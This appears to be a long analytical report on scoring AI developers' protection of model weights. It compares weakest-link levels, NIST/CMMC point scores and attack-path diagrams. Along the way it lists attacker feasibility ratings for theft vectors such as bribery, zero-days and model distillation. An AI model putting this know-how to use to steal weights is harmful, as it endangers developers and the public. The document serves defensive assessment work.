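| A | 26 | 40 | 39 | 0 | SL2 |
| B | 26 | 40 | 10 | 0 | SL2 |
| C | 26 | 39 | 40 | 30 | SL1 |
| D | 25 | 40 | 40 | 41 | None |

Developer D has 146 of the 147 measures up to SL4 and no level at all.

### Support in RAND's text

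Three passages in RAND's report support the rule. The most direct one makes the benchmarks cumulative, so an assessor would have to ignore it to award SL3 to Developer C.

RAND sorts its 38 attack vectors into nine categories, such as running unauthorized code, physical access and human intelligence (bribery, extortion and planted employees). In the second passage, it warns that extra investment against one category "does not compensate for gaps" in another, because vectors from different categories can often act as independent paths to the weights. Even a system excellent in every other respect may be open to distillation, in which a thief trains a new model on the outputs of the original. A total score that lets strong results offset weak ones would hide such a gap.

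The third passage is RAND's rule that if one independent security layer fails, the system's security counts as having failed, even if the other layers hold.

Only the first of these passages covers every measure, and it describes what a benchmark contains, not how to grade a developer that has most of those measures. The second compares whole categories of attack and doesn't address a developer that has two measures against the same attack and loses one. RAND also expected organizations to be able to judge whether they "roughly" meet a level, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that a single gap lowers a developer's level. RAND's text therefore supports taking the minimum across attack categories more firmly than taking it across individual measures.

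### Separate routes and backup safeguards

The argument for the rule is sound when each safeguard blocks a different route. Suppose a thief could reach the weights through a software flaw, a break-in or a bribed employee. The first two each have a 5 percent chance of success, and bribery has a 40 percent chance. A thief who knows this will choose bribery. If the developer spends heavily on software security and cuts the chance of success through a software flaw to 1 percent, the thief's chance is still 40 percent.

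The weakest route matters most even if the thief tries all three. Assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60) ≈ 46 percent

The software improvement lowers this only to 44 percent. Bringing bribery down to 5 percent would lower it to 14 percent.

The argument weakens when a thief has to defeat several safeguards on the same route, because a stronger safeguard can then make up for a weaker one. With two safeguards and an independent 20 percent chance of defeating each, the thief succeeds 4 percent of the time. If the chance of defeating one rises to 40 percent, the developer can restore the original protection by improving the other until the chance of defeating it is 10 percent.

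RAND's lists contain both kinds of safeguard. The restricted software interface and the guarded data center block different routes, so neither can make up for a failure in the other. Passwords and hardware security keys, however, often protect the same login. SL1 requires a minimum password length, and SL2 adds a hardware key for sensitive interactions. If a developer's login system accepts passwords one character too short, the weakest-link rule gives the developer no level, even though a thief who guesses a password still needs the key.

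Some measures don't block a route of attack. Honeypots, for instance, only raise an alarm, and their value is disputed. It would be odd to rate a developer SL2 instead of SL3 only because it lacked honeypots.

A gap may also enable only one step of a longer attack. When estimating an attack vector's feasibility, RAND's experts counted it as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other vectors to finish the theft. An assessor therefore has to trace the rest of the attack path to learn whether a gap matters.

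### Why RAND requires two, four and eight layers

From SL3 upward, RAND treats redundancy as a separate security measure. Each independent layer should hold even when all the others have failed, so security can in principle survive the complete, unexpected failure of one of SL3's two layers, three of SL4's four, or seven of SL5's eight.

The surprises RAND has in mind are mainly zero-days, software flaws still unknown to the vendor and the security community. RAND expects SL3's attackers to have them occasionally and SL4's attackers to have many. SL5's attackers can produce them, along with other unexpected methods, at a high pace. RAND doesn't show how it chose the numbers of layers.

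The following figures assume that a thief has an independent 20 percent chance of defeating each layer. The last column adds a 1 percent chance that one flaw, perhaps in a shared login system, defeats every layer at once.

| Layers | Thief defeats all | After one layer is lost | All layers in place, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
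| 8 | 0.0003% | 0.0013% | 1.0% |

If the layers may share a flaw, going from four to eight adds little protection. An assessor should therefore put more effort into checking that the layers are independent than into counting them.

In every row, losing one layer makes the thief five times as likely to succeed. But a system that has lost one of two layers is in real danger if another fails unexpectedly, while a system that has lost one of eight still has seven. RAND's strict treatment of a failed layer makes sense for judging the level, because a developer with seven layers lacks the margin that SL5 requires, but it is a poor guide to how exposed the weights are.

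Taken literally, the rule could also lower a developer's rating by too many levels. Suppose testers defeat one of a developer's four layers. The remaining three are more than SL3 requires, yet the system has "failed" and so might not qualify for SL3. The developer could avoid that result by declaring only its two best layers, so the rule would penalize it for declaring the others. It makes more sense to exclude the failed layer and see which level the remaining layers support.

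### Minimum rules in other schemes

The US standard for cryptographic modules works this way. Under its previous version, FIPS 140-2, a laboratory rates a module from 1 to 4 in each area that has levels. NIST's *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents* defines the overall rating as the lowest of these, and the module must also meet every requirement in the areas without levels. A module rated 2 in physical security and 3 in every other area with levels is Level 2 overall. FIPS 140-3 keeps the four levels and 11 areas, and under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), a module that falls below Level 1 in any applicable area cannot get a certificate. Software-only modules can leave out physical security, so the same rating can cover fewer areas for one module than another.

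The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) has maturity levels from Zero to Three for eight strategies, such as updating applications, restricting administrators' privileges and keeping backups. The Directorate advises organizations to reach the same level in all eight before moving higher, because the strategies complement one another. This advice came with an update in July 2021, as Bushell-Embling reported in *ACSC updates Essential Eight guidance* (2021). According to AC3, a company that sells security services, the lowest of the eight scores sets the overall one. However, an organization can still qualify for a level under the official model if it uses exceptions appropriately. It should keep them few and narrow, document and approve them, and review them regularly.

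IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, has seven foundational requirements, including user authentication, data confidentiality and timely response to events. Each gets its own security level from 0 to 4 (unrelated to RAND's levels), and the seven levels are listed together as a vector. If the target for part of a factory is (3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3) and its systems achieve (3, 4, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3), they miss the target because the fifth number, which covers restrictions on data flow, is too low. The higher second number doesn't make up for it. The vector shows both differences from the target, whereas a single overall minimum would show only a 2.

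### How small errors become large ones

A rule that requires a perfect list also requires nearly perfect assessors. Suppose a developer meets all 40 new SL3 measures, and the assessor has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly failing each one. The developer passes only if the assessor makes no such mistake:

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45 percent

More than half of fully compliant developers would fail. The problem gets worse as the list grows:

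| List | Passes with 2% error | Passes with 0.2% error |
|---|---|---|
| SL3's 40 new measures | 45% | 92% |
| The same measures split into 55 items | 33% | 90% |
| Complete SL3 list, 106 measures | 12% | 81% |
| Complete SL4 list, 147 measures | 5% | 75% |

The 2 percent error rate is an assumption, and it is probably too low, since assessors often disagree over loose wording. Real errors also tend to cluster. If a few strict assessors made most of the mistakes, more of the compliant developers would get a clean result, but those assigned a strict assessor would have almost no chance of one.

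The errors make a failure much less informative than a pass. A failure on a single item could easily be the assessor's mistake. A pass is good evidence that the developer meets the list, even if the assessor also has a 2 percent chance of overlooking a real gap. A developer with one gap among the 40 measures would pass only if the assessor overlooked it and wrongly failed none of the other 39, which would happen about 0.9 percent of the time.

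The remedy that requires the least extra work is to have a second assessor recheck every failed item before it lowers the level. If the second assessor catches nine in ten of the items wrongly failed, the error rate falls to 0.2 percent and a compliant developer's chance of passing the full SL3 list rises from 12 to 81 percent. But rechecking only the failures can only raise results, and the second assessor will sometimes excuse a real gap. The second assessor should therefore also recheck some of the passes, starting with the items that protect the weights most directly.

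### What the rule leaves out

Even with perfect assessors, the level is a poor measure of how much work remains. Developer A lacks one SL3 measure and developer B lacks thirty, but both are at SL2, regardless of which measure A lacks. If A lacks the software interface that keeps researchers from copying the weights, the weights may be equally easy to steal from either developer. If A lacks only the risk register, a written list of known security risks, A is clearly safer.

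This rule affects what developers choose to fix. Suppose a developer has ten SL3 gaps, and one of them will take two years to close because it needs a new building. Closing the other nine would make the weights safer, but the developer's level wouldn't rise until the tenth was closed too. The developer could raise its level sooner by persuading the assessor that the tenth requirement doesn't apply, so the assessor should expect most of the argument to be about that requirement.

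The rule also gives no credit for starting early on slow measures from higher levels, which RAND advises when time is short. For example, two developers at SL2 might both want to reach SL4 in three years. Each needs a year to finish the SL3 measures and three years to build an SL4 facility. For simplicity, no other SL4 measure takes longer than the facility.

| | Finishes SL3 first | Starts the facility at once |
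|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | SL3 | SL2 |
| After 18 months | SL3 | SL3 |
| After 3 years | SL3 | SL4 |
| After 4 years | SL4 | SL4 |

The second developer reaches SL3 six months late because some of its staff are working on the facility. At the end of the first year, it has the lower level, even though it is the only one on track to meet the deadline.

The result correctly describes protection on that date. A half-built facility doesn't stop anyone, and for those six months the second developer is more exposed to criminals and insiders. But the level is a poor measure of progress toward SL4, and a regulator or board that relied on it would reward the wrong plan.

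The same difficulty will arise with research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also made their five insight security levels cumulative, and they advise organizations that may eventually need the top two to plan now for measures that take a long time, such as buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks. On their scale, protecting an insight first requires what they call an "appropriate" level of weight security, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Under a strict weakest-link rule, one gap in weight security could therefore lower a developer's level on both scales.

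### Repairing the rule

An assessor could take the minimum across RAND's nine attack categories instead of across every item. But if each category still requires all its items, the overall result will be the same, because the lowest item will set the level of its category. The assessor therefore also has to tolerate some gaps within a category, and distinguishing separate routes from backup safeguards can help decide which ones.

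For example, the SL3 benchmark for physical security requires two barriers on every path to the machines and frequent sweeps for intruders, such as hourly ones. If a developer has the barriers but sweeps only every three hours, the physical category could stay at SL3 with a recorded gap, because an intruder would still have to get through both barriers. The category would drop to SL2 if any path had only a single locked door. Tolerating a gap is more lenient than accepting a substitute, since the developer has added nothing in place of the missing sweeps. Allowing only one such gap per category would keep the exception small.

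Sorting the items into categories takes judgment, because RAND doesn't give a full mapping from measures to attack vectors. Logging, for instance, helps against several categories of attack, while the size of the security team belongs to none. An assessor could list items like logging under every category they help against and put general items like team size in a tenth group. Each category also contains several attack routes. Physical access includes both planted devices and armed break-ins, so a safeguard against one is no backup for the other.

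A second fix is to apply the strict rule only to a short list of items that a developer must meet to qualify for a level. RAND's summaries of the levels show which measures it considered most important. At SL2, RAND says it is critical to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems. At SL3, it gives similar weight to reducing the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces they use and maintaining independent layers of defense. It also says it is critical that nobody can bypass two-person approval of security-relevant code.

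A short list of required items is less vulnerable to assessors' mistakes. With 12 required items and a 2 percent error rate per item, a compliant developer would pass that part of the assessment 78 percent of the time, or 98 percent of the time if a second assessor rechecked the failures. The assessor would still need a rule for the other items, such as a points threshold, or developers could neglect them. RAND's experts disagreed about which measures contribute most to security, especially at the higher levels, so any short list for SL4 or SL5 would be open to dispute.

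The third repair leaves the rule alone and publishes a profile beside the level. For a developer that meets every item up to SL3 except the second locked entryway, and has also finished its SL4 supply chain work, the profile might look like this:

| Attack category | Level |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | SL3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | SL3 |
| Undermining the access control system | SL3 |
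| Bypassing the primary security system | SL3 |
| AI-specific attacks | SL3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | SL3 |
| Unauthorized physical access | SL2 |
| Supply chain attacks | SL4 |
| Human intelligence | SL3 |
| **Overall** | **SL2** |

The overall level is still SL2, but a reader can see that one category is responsible and that the developer has begun SL4 work. There is a precedent in the international standard for cryptographic modules (ISO, 2025), which describes choosing either an overall rating or a level within each area to suit the application. For weight security, the profile seems the safest of the three repairs because it adds information without excusing any gap.

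Its main drawback is that thieves can read it too, and from the profile above they would know to start with the data center. SL4 already requires developers to keep sensitive details of their weight security confidential, and it makes sense to do the same for an open gap at any level. A developer could publish its overall level and the number of unmet items, give the full profile to its board, regulators and outside reviewers, and release the category results once it has closed the gaps.

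## Point-weighted scores and the US defense contractor method

The weakest-link rule can put a developer with one gap at the same level as a developer with thirty. A point-weighted score separates them by subtracting points for every gap, with more points for serious gaps. The US defense department has used such a score since 2020 to grade contractors against NIST SP 800-171, the standard that RAND includes in its SL3 benchmark. An AI developer could calculate the same score for the systems that hold its weights.

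### How the 110-point method works

A contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement in Revision 2 of the standard. It loses five, three or one points for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on the harm the gap could do. The scoring rule in the eCFR sets these values:

| Points lost | Stated effect of the gap | Example | Requirements | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of sensitive data | Limiting access to authorized users | 42 | 210 |
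| 5, or 3 if partly effective | Depends on how far the contractor has got | Multifactor authentication; validated encryption | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | Specific and confined | Screening staff before giving them access | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | Limited or indirect | Locking idle screens | 51 | 51 |
| No score | The assessor can't complete the assessment | System security plan | 1 | – |
| **Total** | | | **110** | **313** |

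A contractor with only a security plan therefore scores 110 − 313 = −203. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment to NIST Standards* (2025) gives the same range, from −203 to 110.

NIST divides its requirements into 31 basic ones and 79 derived ones, which add detail. Apart from the security plan, missing any basic requirement loses five or three points. All 51 one-point requirements are derived.

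Only two requirements have partial deductions. For multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, a contractor loses three points if it covers only remote and privileged users (such as administrators), and five if it covers only general users or nobody. For encryption, a contractor loses three points if the product it uses isn't validated under NIST's standard for cryptographic modules, and five if it doesn't encrypt at all.

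The department makes the first exception because contractors usually begin with remote and privileged users, who are fewer and more critical. An AI developer could sensibly begin there too, but the assessor would have to count every researcher who can read or copy the weights as privileged. Otherwise, a developer could lose only three points even though one stolen password would still give access to the weights.

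The method is older than CMMC. In 2019, a Defense Department inspector general found that contractors didn't consistently implement the required safeguards, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit agency. The department then relied on contractors' word that they met the standard, as it acknowledged when it added CMMC to the Code of Federal Regulations. An interim rule on assessing contractors took effect on November 30, 2020 (Federal Register, 2024).

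The DoD Assessment Methodology of that period also starts at 110 and sets each deduction by the requirement's importance, according to a summary by the consultancy ITG. It also assigns each score a confidence level, which is low for a contractor's own "Basic" assessment and high for a "High" assessment by the department's staff. An assessor of weight security could do the same, because a 104 that the developer gave itself is weaker evidence than a 104 from somebody who tested the systems.

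### Reading a score

Suppose a contractor has multifactor authentication only for remote and privileged users, uses encryption without validation, and has ten one-point gaps:

110 − 3 − 3 − (10 × 1) = 94

It fully meets 98 of the 110 requirements, or 89 percent.

A score of 94 looks like 94 out of 110, or 85 percent, but the scale doesn't work that way because the possible deductions add up to 313. A contractor that lacks 22 of the five-point requirements scores zero even though it meets the other 88. It is more informative to calculate the share of points that a contractor has kept:

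share kept = (score + 203) / 313

| Score | Share of points kept |
|---|---|
| 110 | 100% |
| 104 | 98% |
| 94 | 95% |
| 85 | 92% |
| 0 | 65% |
| −142 | 19% |

By this measure the department's pass mark of 88, which looks like 80 percent, requires 93 percent of the points.

Two contractors can both score 85 with very different gaps. One might have five five-point gaps because it doesn't limit access to authorized users, verify identities at login, scan for vulnerabilities, fix known flaws or protect against malware. The other might have 25 one-point gaps, such as unlocked idle screens, unsynchronized clocks and unescorted visitors.

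A plain count would make the first contractor look much better, with 105 requirements met against 85 for the second. Weighting by points corrects some of that error, but the two still get equal scores, and most attackers would much rather target the first. A thief doesn't need to exploit every gap. If anyone can log in, the other requirements the contractor meets may not matter.

The main weakness of adding points is that enough minor safeguards can make up for a missing major one, unless the major one is worth more points than all the minor ones together. Under the department's point values, the 51 one-point requirements together are worth more than ten of the five-point ones.

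The method handles assessors' mistakes better than the weakest-link rule does. If an assessor has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly failing each requirement, a contractor that meets all 109 scored requirements would lose about six points on average (2 percent of 313) and would typically score 104, give or take five.

The same calculation shows why small differences in score may not be meaningful. If one developer scores 104 and another 99, a couple of mistaken verdicts could account for the whole gap.

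### What happened when someone checked a score

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSECORP didn't update the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had made false claims for payment. The whistleblower who brought the case was due $851,000 of the settlement.

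The company's score of 104 is 246 points above the audit's −142, a difference that loose wording could hardly explain. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reports that the audit found the company lacked 78 percent of the required measures. That is about 86 of the 110 requirements. A score of −142 would mean losing an average of nearly three points for each, which is at least arithmetically plausible. The Department of Justice doesn't explain how the company arrived at 104, but the company admitted that it had not fully implemented the standard at any time from January 2018 to February 2023.

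The error was in the verdicts, not the point values, so a level based on the weakest link would also have been wrong. But a single number makes such an error harder to notice, because someone who sees only "104" can't tell which requirements were judged to be met. A developer that reports a point score should attach the verdict on every item, at least for readers it trusts with its security details.

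The score was also out of date for a long time. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), the settlement was the first under the False Claims Act over a contractor's failure to revise its score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. An AI developer's systems change quickly, so its assessor should set an expiry date for the score and list the events that require a new one, such as a move to another data center.

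One whistleblower's case can't show how often contractors overstate their scores. The inspector general's 2019 finding suggests that gaps were widespread, but it doesn't give the typical size of the error. Outside assessors need checking as well. Mondaq's *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting, Heightening Compliance Risks* reports that a 2025 audit found the department hadn't effectively carried out its procedures for checking that assessment firms were eligible before authorizing them. That casts some doubt on the certificates, but it isn't evidence that any particular firm got a score wrong.

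### Where CMMC stands in late 2026

CMMC was supposed to replace many self-reported scores with outside assessments. Its first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, took effect on November 10, 2025. The second phase would have added third-party assessments a year later. Government-run Level 3 reviews were to follow in November 2027 and full coverage in November 2028, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*.

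On July 13, 2026, the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase and gave a task force 60 days to review the program. In the meantime, it is enforcing Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 through the first phase's self-assessments, which remain in place, and selected assessments of its own (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). The 110-point method is therefore still in use, but with less outside checking than the department had planned.

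According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memo directed contracting officers to remove third-party Level 2 and government Level 3 assessments from solicitations and, at the next suitable opportunity, from existing contracts. Morrison Foerster's *Department of War Suspends CMMC* (2026) explains that contractors won't need either assessment unless the department reinstates the requirement or imposes a new one.

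The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) attributes the change to the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors to meet the November deadline. GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. The department relies on about 200,000 companies, although many of them would not have needed a third-party assessment.

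Contractors and others sent more than 1,100 responses to the review, and over half of the respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The options include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, a move to Revision 3 of the standard and a narrower restart of the second phase. These were still recommendations on October 30, when the security company Hive Systems summarized them in *CMMC Pause*.

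Cost is a weak objection for leading AI developers. GAO reports official estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 per CMMC assessment, depending on the type, which is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. The shortage of assessors is a more serious problem, because someone judging weight security needs to understand AI research systems as well as NIST's requirements.

Moving to Revision 3 would also change the scores. The Department of Defense said in 2025 that it would develop a new scoring method for that revision. Until it does, a developer should name Revision 2 beside any score out of 110. RAND's measure also refers to Revision 2.

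### A weighted score for AI developers' policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the organization SaferAI, have already applied an aggregate score to AI developers, though to their written policies and not to their security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers gave each company a percentage on each criterion, then weighted the criteria and combined the results.

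Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The team also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion:

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
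| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **54%** |

If each dimension counts for a quarter, the four ceilings average 53.75 percent, which rounds to the overall figure of 54 percent. With those weights, a company that raised either its governance score or its risk treatment score by 20 percentage points would gain five points overall, so strength in one dimension can offset weakness in another.

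The overall percentage is a poor guide to weight security because protection against model theft is only part of one dimension, risk treatment, which also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. A company could greatly improve its promises about weight security and hardly change its total. Stelling and colleagues also warn that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, and note that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

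The team published a score, supporting quotations and its reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a reader who dislikes the weights can replace them and recalculate. Publishing the same detail would still be useful for RAND's benchmarks.

The other is the peer ceiling. Suppose three developers have 24, 22 and 20 of the 41 new SL4 measures, and 33 of the measures are in place at one or more of them. The ceiling would be 33, or 80 percent. At least one company would have found each of those 33 feasible, which is useful to know when a developer says that a measure isn't feasible. One company still might not be able to run all 33 together, since some may conflict or compete for the same staff. Developers would also have to share their results with someone they trusted, because SL4 requires them to keep such details confidential.

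### Does a score of 104 satisfy RAND's SL3 measure?

RAND asks a developer at SL3 to have the measures in NIST SP 800-171 "or equivalent". A developer with 104 points has lost six, and it could have lost them in several ways:

| Gaps behind the score | Requirements fully met |
|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication only for remote and privileged users; encryption without validation | 108 |
| No limit on who can log in; idle screens don't lock | 108 |
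| Six one-point gaps, including control of data flows, separation of duties and training on insider threats | 104 |

In each case the developer lacks something in the standard, so it does not meet the SL3 measure. A developer with an equivalent safeguard for every gap would meet it, but an assessor who accepted those safeguards would have no reason to subtract the points.

CMMC's own rules are just as strict here, since a contractor can't begin a Level 3 assessment without the maximum score at Level 2. CMMC Level 3 is a separate line in the SL3 table and includes every Level 2 safeguard, so a developer with 104 points fails both lines for the same reason.

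Even a score of 110 wouldn't show that a developer had met a RAND security level, because CMMC counts some documented gaps as MET and covers the systems that hold government information, not necessarily those that hold the weights. The assessor would have to rescore the systems that hold the weights and count documented gaps as unmet in anything that directly protects the weights.

Some of the point values fit model weights poorly. The department subtracts one point if a contractor doesn't control the flow of sensitive information, the same as if it doesn't lock idle screens, yet limiting what can leave is the main purpose of SL3's restricted interface to the weights. It also subtracts only one point each for failing to separate employees' duties and failing to train staff to notice insider threats, though insiders are one of the two threats SL3 is meant to stop. It subtracts five for failing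 to authorize wireless connections before allowing them. These values may be reasonable for an ordinary defense contractor, but an AI developer could fail all three of the requirements most relevant to insiders taking weights and still report a score of 107.

The assessor should therefore record "unmet" for the NIST line, followed by the score and the list of gaps. The score helps show that the developer is close and track its progress.

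### Putting points on the rest of the list

RAND's other measures have no point values, so an assessor who wanted a single score for SL3 would have to invent them. The department's three descriptions of harm are a reasonable starting point. The assessor could deduct five points for a missing measure if its absence could lead to theft of the weights, three if the effect is confined and one if it is indirect. Deciding which description applies would be difficult, because RAND's experts disagreed about which measures contribute most.

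Suppose developer P lacks only honeypots and advanced red-teaming, and developer Q lacks only the second locked entryway to its data center. Two assessors might assign these values:

| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 1 | 3 |
| Advanced red-teaming | 3 | 5 |
| Second locked entryway | 5 | 5 |
| **P loses** | **4** | **8** |
| **Q loses** | **5** | **5** |

The first assessor ranks P higher and the second ranks Q higher, though they agree on every fact. Both sets of values are defensible, so an assessor should publish the chosen set in advance.

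The simplest alternative is to give every item one point, as the department does at CMMC Level 3, whose 24 extra requirements protect against advanced attackers. Equal points treat every item as equally important, which is not very believable, but they don't imply a precision that the evidence lacks. They would suit SL4 and SL5 better than SL1 and SL2, where the experts largely agreed.

The NIST score should stay separate from the total, as it would in a plain count. Its 313 points would make up 62 percent of the total even if each of the other 39 new SL3 measures got the maximum five points. Scaling the whole standard down to five points wouldn't help much, because a developer scoring 104 would then lose only 0.1 points, even if it didn't limit who can log in.

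A total score for the complete SL3 list would let a developer make up for missing SL1 measures with new SL3 ones, contrary to RAND's cumulative design. CMMC avoids this problem by requiring a perfect Level 2 score before it counts any Level 3 points. An assessor could similarly require all SL1 and SL2 measures before awarding points for SL3. This would bring back the weakest-link rule for those 66 measures, along with its sensitivity to mistakes, so a second assessor should recheck any failure among them.

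Weight security also needs an equivalent of the security plan, a requirement that must be met before any score is given. The best candidate is the inventory of every copy of the weights, which RAND requires from SL2 up. Without it, the assessor can't know which systems to examine, and a high score might cover only the copies the developer remembered.

Even with well-chosen values, a point system would still treat the harm from each gap as separate. If a thief has an independent 20 percent chance of defeating each of two safeguards on the same route, removing one safeguard raises the chance of theft from 4 to 20 percent, and removing the other as well raises it to 100 percent. The first gap adds 16 percentage points of risk and the second adds 80, but the developer loses the same number of points for each. To score the pair correctly, the assessor has to know that both safeguards protect the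 same route.

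## Weighting gaps by the attack paths they open

An assessor who diagrams a thief's possible routes to the model weights can see which safeguards protect the same route. How much a missing safeguard counts then depends on what still stands between the thief and the weights. RAND provides much of the information needed for such a diagram but does not include one.

### RAND's feasibility scores

RAND's experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 attack vectors. The table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives the results on a scale of 1 to 5, with each step covering 20 percentage points. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. Here are seven of the 38 rows:

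| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff, for example by phishing) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
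| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

When RAND assigned measures to levels, its threshold for treating a vector as feasible was a score above 1. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, for example, which fits RAND's decision to leave insiders out of SL2. Applying the threshold to the whole table gives this distribution:

| First feasible for | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | Social engineering, exposed passwords, misconfigured systems |
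| OC2 | 5 | Individual zero-days, compromised equipment suppliers |
| OC3 | 14 | Bribery, wiretaps, model distillation |
| OC4 | 8 | Planted job candidates, side-channel attacks, armed break-ins |
| OC5 | 1 | Military takeover |

The last two rows make nine vectors that are out of reach for OC1 to OC3, although RAND's text counts eight.

The threshold is too coarse for weighting gaps. It counts both social engineering and wiretaps as feasible for OC3 attackers, although social engineering scores 5 and will probably work, while wiretaps score 2 and probably won't. An assessor could use the scores themselves as weights, but RAND didn't design them for that. The experts were scoring attacks on an average technology company with roughly SL1 security, and a developer seeking SL3 should be much harder to attack. The scores also already account for the earlier steps an attack depends on, so multiplying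 them along a path would count some of the difficulty twice. The bands are also wide enough that three steps scoring 3 each would have a combined chance of success anywhere from 6 percent (0.4³) to 22 percent (0.6³).

An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. Each score covers a single operation. If five groups each have an independent 15 percent chance of success with the same vector, the chance that at least one succeeds is 56 percent.

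Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared attackers' capabilities with the strength of defenses for research secrets. Experts judged whether each attack was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it, and the team calculated "gap scores" from the difference to find levels that were too weak or too strong. An assessor could do the same for one developer's safeguards. But the experts answered yes or no, and the team converted their answers to a five-point scale, so a middling score may reflect divided opinion rather than a middling chance of success.

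### From vectors to paths

RAND doesn't publish a list of which measure blocks which vector. Its appendix tags groups of measures with codes from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but these codes identify types of security work, such as access control (PR.AC), rather than attacks. A few entries do name the attack they counter. For instance, SL5 requires computation to take constant time so that attackers can't learn about the weights by timing it. For most measures, the assessor has to work out which vectors they block.

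Attackers combine vectors, so matching measures to vectors isn't enough. RAND gives the example of a breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager. The attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, more than two years after a patch came out. They installed a keylogger, captured the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material. The unpatched flaw would probably have appeared on a checklist as one late update, on a computer many assessors would have left out of scope.

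An assessor can draw the paths in four steps:

1. Start from the inventory of copies of the weights, and make a separate drawing for each copy unless several have identical protection.
2. Work out how each kind of attacker at the target level could reach the copy. For SL3, this means both outside criminals and insiders. RAND's nine attack categories can serve as a checklist.
3. Place each safeguard on the steps that it blocks. One safeguard can appear on several paths.
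4. Remove the safeguards that the developer lacks and see what remains.

This is a lot of work. At SL3, 29 vectors are feasible for OC3 and five environments need protection, so the assessor has 145 combinations to consider before joining any into a longer attack. The assessor can dismiss many of these quickly, such as those involving on-premises customers if the developer has none.

Each gap then belongs to one of three classes:

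| Class | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a path alone | Nothing the thief still has to defeat | A forgotten copy of the weights on a server that every employee can read |
| Opens a path only with another gap | At least one working safeguard on every path through the gap | The weight servers share the office network, but still limit how much data can leave |
| Opens no path | All paths remain as they were | The developer has no risk register |

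A gap's class can change when another gap appears. If the servers in the middle row also lost their output limit, the two gaps together might open a path to the weights, which the developer could close by fixing either one. The assessor should list such pairs together, because reporting them as two moderate gaps would hide the path.

A measure can be useful even if its absence opens no path. A honeypot doesn't block attackers, but its alarm can help the security team stop a theft. The assessor can count the alarm as a safeguard on a path if a test shows that the team would respond before the thief finished copying the weights. Other measures, such as a minimum size for the security team, keep the rest working, so a gap in one of them may later cause gaps elsewhere.

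### Attack trees, attack graphs and cut sets

One standard way for security engineers to diagram an attack is an attack tree, which puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to achieve it on branches below. Some branches are alternatives, while others are steps that are all required. The security writer Bruce Schneier popularized the method in his 1999 article "Attack Trees".

An attack graph shows the positions an attacker can reach, such as controlling a staff laptop or logging in to a weight server, with arrows for the actions that lead from one to the next. A laptop that several attacks pass through needs to appear only once. Cynthia Phillips and Laura Painton Swiler introduced the term in 1998, according to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013).

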